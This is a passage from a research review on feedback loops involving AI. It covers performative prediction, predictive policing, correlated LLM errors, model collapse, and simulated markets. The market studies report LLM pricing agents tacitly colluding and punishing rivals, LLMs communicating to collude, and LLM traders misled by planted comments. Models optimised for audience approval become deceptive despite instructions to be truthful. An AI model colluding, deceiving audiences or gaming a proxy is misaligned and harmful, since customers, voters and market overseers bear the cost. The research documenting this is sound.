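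Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin also bears on Russell's worry about feeds that make their users more predictable, if the coin is replaced by a person deciding whether to click. Suppose that 60% of a group would click if nobody predicted anything, and that each point by which the prediction departs from 50% moves the true rate 0.2 points in the same direction. Ordinary retraining settles on a prediction of 62.5%, which matches the true rate. A system that took its own influence into account would make the smallest average error by predicting 66.7%, although the true rate would then be 63.3%. The exaggerated prediction reduces the average error because it moves the true rate further from 50%, the rate at which clicks are hardest to predict. Ordinary retraining does not arrive at this prediction because it ignores the effect of predictions on the data.

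The theory's weak point is that applying it requires knowing the sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues used a real credit-scoring dataset in their simulation but had to assume how applicants would react to the score. Measuring that reaction would mean deliberately changing predictions and watching what people do.

### Patrols that follow the record

The bank at least sees what happens to everyone it lends to, but feedback is harder to detect when the software's decisions determine where anyone looks. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police, who then add to those records.

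In a simplified version, two districts have equal crime, but the police start with 11 recorded incidents in one and 10 in the other. Every day a single patrol goes to the district with more recorded incidents, finds one incident and records it. After 100 days the totals are 111 and 10. The first district appears to have 92% of the crime, only because it started with one extra recorded incident. Every recorded incident is real, and each patrol seems to confirm that the software sent it to the right place.

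Ensign and colleagues use a less extreme rule, which chooses the district to patrol at random, with probability proportional to its recorded incidents. If the first district has 11 incidents and the second has 10, the first has 11 chances in 21. This process is called a Pólya urn, after a model in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn of red and black balls, then puts it back with another of the same colour. When crime is equal, each district's share of patrols fluctuates at first and then settles at a value that depends on the starting record and chance in the early draws. Starting from 11 incidents and 10, the first district ends up with between 42% and 63% of patrols about two times in three. If each district starts with one incident, every split is equally likely. The police could collect data this way for ever without learning that the two districts have the same amount of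 crime.

The result is worse when crime rates differ. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, every patrol eventually goes to the second district, even though it has only 52% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Of the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the busier one ended up with all the patrols, when it should have received 56.7%.

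Residents also report crimes wherever police are patrolling, which weakens the feedback loop. If the police give equal weight to these reports and their own discoveries, the formula sends about 60% of patrols to the busier Oakland district, which is only slightly too many. This assumes that people in both districts report crime at its true rate, but considerable evidence shows that reporting varies by area and type of crime. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other cities used, runaway feedback remained a problem even with many reports.

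The proposed correction is to add each incident that patrols discover to the record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one gets 90% of patrols. Of every 100 incidents that patrols discover, 90 will come from that district. The police would discard 90% of those and 10% of the other district's 10, leaving nine from each, so the record would grow at the same rate in both. They can do this to the data without changing the software. In simulations with the correction, PredPol's predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct value.

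The correction fails if a district gets no patrols, as in the simplified version of the model, because there are no data to reweight and no way to discover the mistake. It also cannot correct for prejudice in what officers choose to record once they arrive. The model does not show how police forces actually used such predictions, but it does show that people can sometimes control a harmful feedback loop with little effort if they know it exists.

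### When everyone makes the same mistake

Shared errors can do harm without any feedback. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same screening model, the chance is one in ten. Each employer makes as many mistakes as before and has no reason to complain, but a tenth of good applicants cannot get a job with any of them.

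In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that algorithmic monoculture can hurt the decision-makers too. When several firms adopt the same algorithm, they can make worse choices as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces at any one firm, because they lose the benefit of independent second opinions.

For forecasts, a standard formula gives the size of the loss. Take *n* equally good forecasters, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging *n* independent forecasts divides the variance of the error (its average squared size) by *n*. If the errors are correlated, averaging divides the variance only by

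*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

so that is how many independent forecasters the group is worth. When *r* is 0, ten forecasters are worth ten. When *r* is 1, they are worth one.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) applied this to LLMs in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a particular answer proves right, so the price works as a group forecast. The researchers put ten copies of a small LLM from Meta into a simulated market and gave them questions with one true and one false answer. The correlation between the copies' errors was about 0.70. Across four families of models, the correlation between copies of the same model averaged 0.68. With *r* = 0.68, ten forecasters are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent ones.

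Adding more copies hardly helps, because the formula's result can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is about 1.5. In the experiment, markets of 5 to 40 agents chose the right answer 66% to 70% of the time, no better than the 70% for a single agent. Even with a correlation as low as *r* = 0.1, a thousand forecasters are worth slightly less than ten independent ones.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that human or AI judges prefer. In one family of open models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This is uncomfortable because developers use the same kind of training to make models helpful and safe. The most effective remedy was mixing models from different families, which cut the correlation to 0.40. At that level, ten forecasters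 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

The figure of 1.4 has three limitations. The agents answered quiz questions about popular misconceptions, which may have made their errors more alike than they would be in real forecasts. Begin and colleagues compared models only with one another and not with people, who also read the same news and share misconceptions. The models were also small, but this probably matters least, because a 2025 study of more than 350 LLMs by Kim and colleagues, summarised by Begin and colleagues, found that the errors of more capable models were more correlated. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) lists similar results, including stock-price predictions that move together across eight LLMs.

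Agents can all make the same mistake without herding, each deciding alone and without seeing what the others do. The same could happen to people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI advice as a new type of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source. It adds that research on LLM forecasting has focused on accuracy, although the risk of monoculture depends on how much the errors coincide.

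A shared model does little harm if its errors are rare, or if those who rely on it can notice and reverse them. If one bank wrongly refuses someone, that person can go to another bank, as long as it doesn't use the same score.

### Models trained on the output of models

LLMs learn mostly from text on the internet, and they now write a growing part of it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that this could cause model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning rare words, unusual cases and uncommon opinions. In the late stage, its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

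They identify three sources of error that build up over generations of models. A finite sample misses rare cases, a model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may favour some solutions over others. Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse.

A normal distribution loses variance on average if we repeatedly draw 100 numbers from it, estimate its mean and variance from them, and draw the next 100 from the fitted curve. The usual estimate of the variance adds up the squared distances from the sample's own mean and divides by 100. Those squared distances add up to less than the squared distances from the true mean, so the estimate is 1% too low on average. The expected variance therefore shrinks by 1% a generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

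Statisticians can remove this bias by dividing by 99 instead. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with the corrected estimate, even though the correction keeps the expected variance constant. This happens because the errors multiply from one generation to the next, and a quantity that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends up at 75% of where it started. With 100 samples a generation, a typical run keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 generations. The average across runs stays constant because the variance grows in a few of them.

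Collapse is slow when samples are large. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that, for a bell curve, the number of generations before collapse is roughly proportional to the sample size. In their model of text, where each generation learns only how often words occur, a word that appears 10 times in a large original text has between a 10% and a 26% chance of surviving 100 generations. One that appears 1,000 times is almost certain to survive, so any early damage falls on rare words.

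Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and then on its own output over several generations. The model got worse, and by the fifth generation it continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about translations into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

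The main objection to Shumailov and colleagues' theorem is that it assumes each generation's data replace all earlier data, whereas old books and web pages don't disappear when a chatbot writes new ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing data with accumulating them, using linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. Each generation adds random noise. If every new model learns only from the latest data, the noise adds up in full. If the data accumulate, the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the total when it arrives, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

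| What each new model learns from | Error after 10 generations (first model = 1) | Error after 100 generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic data, always the same amount | 10 | 100 | Grows without limit |
| Only the latest synthetic data, but a larger amount each time | about 2.9 | about 5.2 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| The original data and all synthetic data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | Never exceeds 1.64 |

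The middle row shows that enlarging the dataset is not enough if it grows only in proportion to the number of generations. If the amount of synthetic data doubled every generation, the added errors would halve each time and the total would stay below 2. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how fast the data must grow in more general settings.

Experiments with neural networks mostly agreed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories and found that the error rose when model-generated text replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to them. A model that generates the shapes of molecules behaved similarly. For images of faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline, and the model stopped producing minor details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original children's stories, so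 the story experiment shows that keeping a fixed starting dataset prevents further decline, but it does not measure what was lost when AI first took over from human writers.

By 2026, researchers broadly agreed on what happens at two extremes, when model output replaces all earlier training data and when all past data is kept. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports proofs that variety disappears under full replacement, however powerful the model is. For linear regression, *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that, with probability 1, the error grows without limit under full replacement and keeping all past data prevents this.

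The dispute is now about the cases in between. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the output of diffusion models, which are common in image generation, drifted steadily when only 10% of the data in each round were fresh. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) found that one of four sources of error is enough to cause drift, though it notes that careful use of synthetic data can be beneficial. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) gives the most balanced summary: the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept and the growth of the sample.

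Some of the disagreement is about the word "collapse", for which Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four meanings. If it means that errors grow without limit, keeping the original data has been proved to prevent it in some cases. But keeping that data does not prevent collapse in the sense of a model ending up worse than it would have been with human data alone, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence of this loss.

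The stronger form of collapse has not happened to the leading LLMs, which have become much more capable since 2024. AI companies also have a good reason to prevent it, because they would lose customers if their models wrote nonsense. They have less reason to protect rare dialects or minority opinions, whose disappearance might not affect sales or benchmark scores. Losing the tails is therefore the more plausible social harm. Usage records are needed to determine whether this is under way and whether people and chatbots are locking in one another's beliefs.

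### AI that learns from the opinions it shapes

In the models of collapse, software learns directly from software, with no people in between. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) adds people. In its model, people pass errors to one another and pick up errors from AI, and developers then retrain the AI on what people say.

The model tracks the average error among people, *P*, and the error in the AI's output, *A*. People get a share *s* of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Their network multiplies the errors it carries by *a*, through repetition and the algorithms that promote posts. A filter, such as a layer of fact-checking, removes a share *f* of the AI's error before it reaches anyone. Finally, people check or forget a share *v* of all errors. In the next period:

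*P* = (1 − *v*) × [(1 − *s*) × *a* × last *P* + *s* × (1 − *f*) × last *A*]

Retraining then moves the AI's error part of the way towards that of the people. All errors eventually die out if

(1 − *v*) × [(1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × (1 − *f*)] < 1

and they grow if the left side is above 1. The speed of retraining doesn't appear in this condition. It affects how fast errors grow or shrink, but not which of the two happens.

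Suppose people catch 20% of errors, get 30% of their information from AI, and have no filter. If the network multiplies errors by 1.1, the left side is 0.8 × (0.77 + 0.3), or about 0.86, and errors fade. If it multiplies them by 1.5, the left side is 1.08 and errors grow. In that case, filtering out a third of the AI's errors lowers the left side to exactly 1, and any stronger filter makes errors fade again.

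Bos and Bosi's formula does not support their conclusion that a society that relies more on AI needs stronger filters. The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of *a* and 1 − *f*, and 1 − *f* is never more than 1. The left side can therefore exceed 1 only if *a* × (1 − *v*) does, which means that errors would grow even without AI. Bos and Bosi derive the need for stronger filters for societies where errors would fade without AI, but in those societies the formula puts the required level of filtering below zero, so no filter is needed. In the unstable example, relying more on AI helps. If people got 60% of their information from it, the left side would fall to 0.96 and the errors would fade without any filter.

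The reason is that AI in this model replaces human conversation, which amplifies errors, and does not amplify them itself. Real AI may well amplify them. Bos and Bosi count ranking algorithms as part of *a*, and a feed that promoted the least accurate posts could push a stable society over the threshold. The danger would then come more from how posts are ranked than from AI-written text.

Reliance on AI can make people less accurate even when errors don't grow out of control. Bos and Bosi also consider an AI that doesn't learn from people and whose error stays the same in every period. With the milder network, which multiplies errors by 1.1, the average error among people settles at about 63% of the AI's error when they get 30% of their information from it, and at about 74% when they get 60%. In this case, a filter reduces people's error by the same proportion as the AI's, so removing half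 of the AI's error halves the error among people.

Errors last longer when groups talk mainly among themselves, although the threshold stays the same. If a few platforms have most of the influence, filtering those platforms works better than spreading the same effort evenly across all of them.

These results are theoretical, and the equations are an approximation that holds when beliefs are close to the truth. The most important unknown is how much a real network amplifies errors, and how much of that is due to its ranking algorithm. An experiment that changes the ranking for only some users could answer this, but counting AI-written posts would not.

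## Simulated markets with AI sellers and traders

The equations for performative prediction and shared errors rely on assumptions about how each participant reacts to the others. In a simulated market, researchers can observe some of these reactions instead. They put working pricing or trading software into a market with invented customers or an invented stock, and record what it does. They can then rerun the market with one detail changed, which no regulator can do with a real one.

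### The pricing game

Most studies of AI sellers use versions of the same game. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every round, they set prices at the same time, and each potential customer buys from one of them or from neither. Because the products differ slightly, the more expensive firm loses many but not all of its customers.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither firm can earn more by changing its own price while the other's stays the same. At the monopoly price, about 1.92, the two firms together earn as much as they can, so a single owner of both would choose it. A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one. With 100 potential customers, the demand formula gives these profits per round:

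| | Firm B charges 1.47 | Firm B charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A charges 1.47** | A earns 22.3, B earns 22.3 | A earns 36.8, B earns 11.8 |
| **Firm A charges 1.92** | A earns 11.8, B earns 36.8 | A earns 33.7, B earns 33.7 |

Firm A earns more in the current round by charging 1.47 than by charging 1.92, whatever firm B charges. If the firms competed for only one round, both would charge 1.47, although each would earn more if both charged 1.92.

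This changes when the firms set prices repeatedly. Suppose both firms charge 1.92 and A cuts its price to 1.47. A gains 3.1 in that round (a smaller cut, to about 1.66, would gain 7.4). If B then also drops to 1.47, A earns 11.4 less in every following round than before the cut. A single round of retaliation therefore wipes out the gain, and a firm that expects retaliation has good reason to leave its price alone. When firms keep prices high in this way without talking to each other, economists call it tacit collusion. Competition law has trouble dealing with it because a violation generally requires an agreement.

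### Programs that learned to punish

In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested whether simple software would discover tacit collusion by itself. Their sellers used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation it could face. In this game the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, and the score estimates the total profit, now and later, that follows from a choice. After each round the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

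new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best score in the new situation)

The number *α* sets how fast the program learns, and *δ*, slightly below 1, sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest score. It sometimes tests a random price instead, but less and less often. It has no model of its rival, and nobody tells it to cooperate.

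With 15 possible prices, each program had 225 situations to learn about and 3,375 scores to estimate. The programs still settled on prices well above the competitive level, typically earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would have brought. To find out what kept prices high, the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and then both returned to the old level over several rounds. The firm that cut its price first usually lost money by doing so.

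Critics doubted that this would happen outside a simulation, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn and a cleverer competitor could exploit them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) also describes a dispute about whether the result is collusion. Some researchers think that the programs just stopped experimenting before they found out that undercutting is profitable. Customers pay the same either way, but better software should lower prices if they are high because of poor learning, and could raise them if they are high because the programs punish competitors that undercut.

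### Sellers that run on language models

LLMs avoid the training problem because they can set prices from the first round. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the same game for 300 rounds. Each copy received the cost of its product, a record of up to 100 past rounds with both firms' prices, and its own notes from the previous round. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The prompts did not give the demand formula or reveal that the competitor was a machine, and the copies could communicate only through their prices.

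The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running 21 markets with each. One version told the model to explore many pricing strategies but avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier exploration and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the version that mentioned undercutting, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. With the version that stressed profitability, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and total profits came close to the maximum. A shop owner could write either version in good faith without suspecting that one would lead to higher prices.

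When the researchers asked the model whether a lower price than the competitor's sells more, it answered yes 20 times out of 20 under both versions, so missing knowledge does not explain the difference. Fish and colleagues trace part of the effect to concern about price wars. They returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set a price again. This raised its price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

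So the notes do influence prices, but the shifts are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the benchmarks. Retaliation was also mild. Under the profitability wording, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one round, a model's own price was only 0.01 lower in the next. The models seem to have kept prices high at least partly by avoiding price cuts, and to have punished rivals less than the Q-learning programs did.

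The main result held under random changes in demand, with products of unequal quality, and when each seller was given a different wording of the prompt. An instruction to prefer early profits to later ones should encourage undercutting, but the average price stayed at 1.69. In February 2026, after two years of progress in LLMs, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profitability wording. The problem persisted, with an average price of 1.79 and profits a little under halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level.

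Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a weaker effect with another company's model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of markets with the profitability wording and in 29% with the other wording, which produced an average price below that level. The wording therefore affected prices in both companies' models, but price levels differed between them.

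### Whether differences between sellers protect customers

Real competitors rarely run identical software with identical instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced such differences one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both aiming at long-run profit | 22% |
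| One aiming at long-run profit, one at immediate profit | 10% |
| One with good data on its rival's past prices, one with poor data | 7% |
| One LLM and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One LLM and one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

The threat of retaliation explains most of these results. A seller that ignores the future takes the quick gain from a price cut, and one that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably punish a cut. A Q-learning program doesn't pick up the cooperative signals that an LLM sends through its prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one didn't help customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

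Lee found less reassuring results in a simulated market that four AI sellers shared for 200 rounds. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. With four sellers, each has a strong incentive to undercut the others. A firm that drops its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at the monopoly level raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and cuts each rival's to 0.08. Four copies of Claude nevertheless captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, four copies of Gemini captured 72%, and four copies of DeepSeek's model captured 24%. The GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

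Keppo and colleagues concluded that a fourth seller weakens collusion considerably, but in the other study, four copies of Claude or Gemini sustained it. Both studies found fairly weak collusion among four DeepSeek sellers, so the choice of model may matter as much as the number of firms.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices for customers in Lee's study. Overall, mixed markets were no less collusive than markets where all four sellers used the same model. Gemini opened with the highest price and raised the other sellers' prices, so markets that included it were more collusive than the single-model markets for the models they combined. Claude opened lower and followed its rivals' prices down. Only the market with one seller using each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market.

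Gemini also gained less from the high prices than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took its customers. A law that punished whichever firm raised its price first would miss the firms that profited most.

### One model, two outcomes

Firms also decide what the model sees, how often it acts and what form its answer takes. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) show how much these choices matter. Their main experiments use a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Competition between just two firms should then push the price almost down to cost. Most conventional learning programs did reach that price, although those that learned only from their own profits could need millions of rounds.

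In one set-up, much like that of Fish and colleagues, an LLM received the full history of both firms' prices and chose a new price every round. When two of these sellers competed, customers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade. In the other set-up, the LLM received a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and chose a range of prices with a probability for each. A simple program then drew the actual prices from that range, and customers kept 95% of the gains. The second set-up also costs less to run because it calls the LLM less often.

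Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in a market where sellers offered different products. Asking the AI sellers for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the markup above the competitive level. This supports Keppo and colleagues' conclusion that information about rivals helps keep prices high.

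Hiding that information does not reliably keep prices down, however. In one run, a well-informed LLM kept returning to the highest permitted price, 0.36. Its competitor could not see this, but it learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices, and it settled just below 0.36. The market price averaged 0.26 near the end, compared with about 0.11 under competition. Each market that mixed different set-ups was run only once, so the result shows only that this can happen.

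A firm may want an LLM even if using one doesn't lead to high prices. The LLM set-up with summaries undercut conventional learning programs and took 71% to 72% of the industry's profits over 2,000 rounds. Customers benefit from the lower prices at first, but rivals then have a reason to buy LLMs too. Once they do, prices depend on how each firm has set up its model.

This makes collusion hard to detect. An inspector who reads the instructions will find nothing about cartels, and asking the model doesn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into a cartel, it said no. An inspector would have to test the whole system, including its memory and data, against several kinds of competitor.

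Steering prices looks more promising. Garra tested three remedies and found that changing what sellers earned worked better than instructing them. A warning in the instructions reduced pricing above the competitive level but did not end it. Charging sellers the expected cost of damages, which grew with the overcharge, brought prices close to that level. An active new competitor pushed them lower still.

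### Traders who copy and traders who agree

Software that trades shares can also collude. The finance economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators who know something about a share's value and trade through Q-learning programs. When such speculators compete, they trade heavily on what they know, which moves the price towards the true value and uses up their profit. The programs instead learned to trade less aggressively, which kept their profits above the competitive level and made the price less informative for everyone else. In some conditions the threat of retaliation sustained this behaviour, while in others the programs gave up on aggressive trading too quickly after a few unlucky losses. The dispute about the pricing programs involves a similar distinction.

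Another danger is herding, in which a trader can have good private information but ignore it because everyone else seems to be buying. In 2025 Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System, repeated with LLMs an experiment that other researchers had run with finance professionals. Each trader receives a private signal about the value of an asset, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The LLMs followed their private signal 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. But the LLMs herded more when the instructions steered them towards maximising profit in situations where following the crowd was profitable.

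On this evidence, a market with LLM traders would be calmer than one with human traders. But similar models that receive the same news can still all make the same trade, even if none of them is copying the others.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examine that possibility in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven LLMs 64 trading situations and set aside the part of each trade that simply responded to the gap between the price and the true value. The rest of the models' behaviour was correlated, more strongly between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. As with correlated forecasts, adding traders cannot remove a shared error, and here even an unlimited number of models would leave about half the variance of a single model. The link with capability rests on only seven models, however, so a different selection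 could easily change it.

In a simulated market, the models' similarity at first helped the price follow the share's true value, which jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed these changes more closely as LLMs replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

The researchers then added eight comments to every trader's information in every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market with only LLM traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders. Claude Haiku 4.5 traded in the right direction 54% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 42%, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

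The test was severe because every trader read the same false claims, with advice to act on them, and no human or sceptical program traded against them. It shows that agreement among traders is only as reliable as the information they share, but it does not show how often all of them would be misled together. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue from theory that monitoring cannot remove this kind of risk, and that only depending less on a single model can reduce it.

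### Bubbles without bad news

A market can also go wrong with no false information at all. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated an experiment in which six forecasters predict the price of a share for 50 rounds. The share pays an average dividend of 3 per round and the interest rate is 5%, so its fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. The forecasts themselves set the price:

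price = (average forecast for the next round + 3) / 1.05

If everyone predicts 60, the price is 60. If everyone predicts 100, the price is about 98, so the mistaken forecast looks almost right. This is performative prediction with a gain of 1/1.05, or about 0.95. If forecasters expect the price to stay the same, it slowly returns to 60. If they extrapolate a recent rise strongly enough, they push the price increasingly far from 60.

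The researchers first filled each market with six copies of one model and counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. In the original experiment, five of six human groups had produced bubbles. Of 15 LLMs, four produced bubbles in every run and one in 40% of its runs. Another three kept the price at or very near the fundamental value of 60. The remaining seven avoided bubbles but made other errors. Only models of middling ability seemed to produce bubbles, because weaker models could not extrapolate well enough and some of the strongest worked out the fundamental value and kept to it.

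Combining models made the outcome unpredictable. With six different models in one market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six produced them on their own. Some runs were calm for 25 rounds before the price rose sharply. A regulator who had tested each model separately, or watched the combined market for a while, could easily have missed the risk of a bubble.

Gemini 3 Flash, one of the strongest models, always predicted 60 among copies of itself. When placed with five trend-following copies of Qwen3-14B, it soon began to anticipate their predictions, which made the bubbles sharper and earned it 536 points a round against their 388. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously and calmed the market, but it earned only 320 points a round while the Qwen models around it earned 406. A firm choosing between the two models therefore has little reason to pick the one that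 steadies the price.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used a more realistic market in which LLM agents submitted buy and sell orders for a share worth 14. Like human investors, the LLMs tended to sell shares that had risen in price and expected recent price movements to continue. A recent rise of 10% added about 1 percentage point to the return they forecast for the current round and about 6 points to the return they forecast over the next ten rounds. The LLMs also acted on their forecasts more directly than human investors usually do.

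Mispricing again depended heavily on the model. With Llama 3.1 70B, the typical error was nearly 11 on a share worth 14, whereas the newer Llama 3.3 70B priced it almost perfectly. Upgrading a model can therefore change how a market behaves without anyone intending it. When a market mixed two models, mispricing usually fell between the levels each produced alone, although in some markets the more bubble-prone model dominated. This is less alarming than the random outcomes that Saxena and colleagues observed. Bubbles shrank when instructions discouraged trend-following and similar habits, and grew when instructions encouraged them.

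Both experiments are easier than real investing because traders can calculate the asset's value by dividing a known dividend by a known interest rate. This is a textbook exercise, and LLMs are trained on textbooks. Nobody can calculate a real company's value this way, so a model that avoids a bubble in the laboratory may have no comparable benchmark for judging prices in a real market.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

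In "Moloch's Bargain" (2025), Batu El and James Zou studied competition through words instead of prices. LLMs wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and an LLM simulating different audience members chose between rival versions. The researchers then trained the models on the winning versions, which made them optimize more strongly for audience approval, a proxy objective.

| Contest | Gain from training | Accompanying change |
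|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attracting attention online | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The models were deceptive despite instructions to stay truthful. Small gains came with much larger relative increases in harmful content, as Goodhart's law would predict when a proxy rewards persuasive claims whether or not they are true.

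The percentages are easy to misread, because a large relative increase in dishonest messages can still leave most messages honest. The simulated audience also had no way to punish a lie. Real customers can return a disappointing product, leave a bad review or sue, and these responses weaken the feedback loop. They work better against false claims about products than against political claims that voters may never be able to check, so the election and social media results are more worrying.

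### What the simulated markets leave out

Across these studies, harmful outcomes appeared even though no one had told the models to collude, inflate a bubble or lie. The outcomes also changed greatly with seemingly minor details, such as a sentence of instructions, a model's version or the choice between a full price history and a summary. The studies disagree about whether variety helps. Keppo and colleagues found that differences between sellers often lowered prices, but Lee found that they did not do so reliably, and a mixture of traders was sometimes less stable than most of its members would have been alone. Using different models is therefore less protective than the arithmetic of correlated errors suggests, because it guards against identical mistakes but not against models that adapt to one another.

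The simulations leave out several features that would make real markets safer. High profits attract new competitors, but most of the simulations fix the number of firms. Customers can wait, complain or look elsewhere in ways that a demand formula doesn't capture. Managers can overrule a strange price, and some commercial pricing agents only propose changes for a person to approve. Exchanges can halt trading, and human investors may bet against a bubble.

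Other omissions could make these studies understate the risk. Real traders can borrow to buy shares, which magnifies both booms and crashes, but the agents in Ouyang and Sui's market could not. Sellers in the pricing studies could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which LLMs could communicate in other ways and did so to collude.

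The simulations don't show how common these conditions are. Some airlines and a large Chinese second-hand marketplace have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but too recently for there to be much public data. Economists studying older pricing software found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local market had adopted it, but not when only one had, as one would expect from the logic of retaliation.

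## Randomised experiments with people using feeds and chatbots

Simulated markets show how software can affect other software. Its effect on people is harder to measure because people choose what they use. Someone with strong political views follows political accounts and sees an angry feed whatever the ranking algorithm does, so a survey that links angry feeds to angry users is weak evidence that the algorithm made them angry. Randomised experiments avoid this problem because chance decides who gets which feed or chatbot.

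### How an engagement-ranked feed works

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An engagement-ranked feed usually adds posts from other accounts and sorts everything by what the user is likely to do. For each post, the software estimates the probability of several reactions, multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

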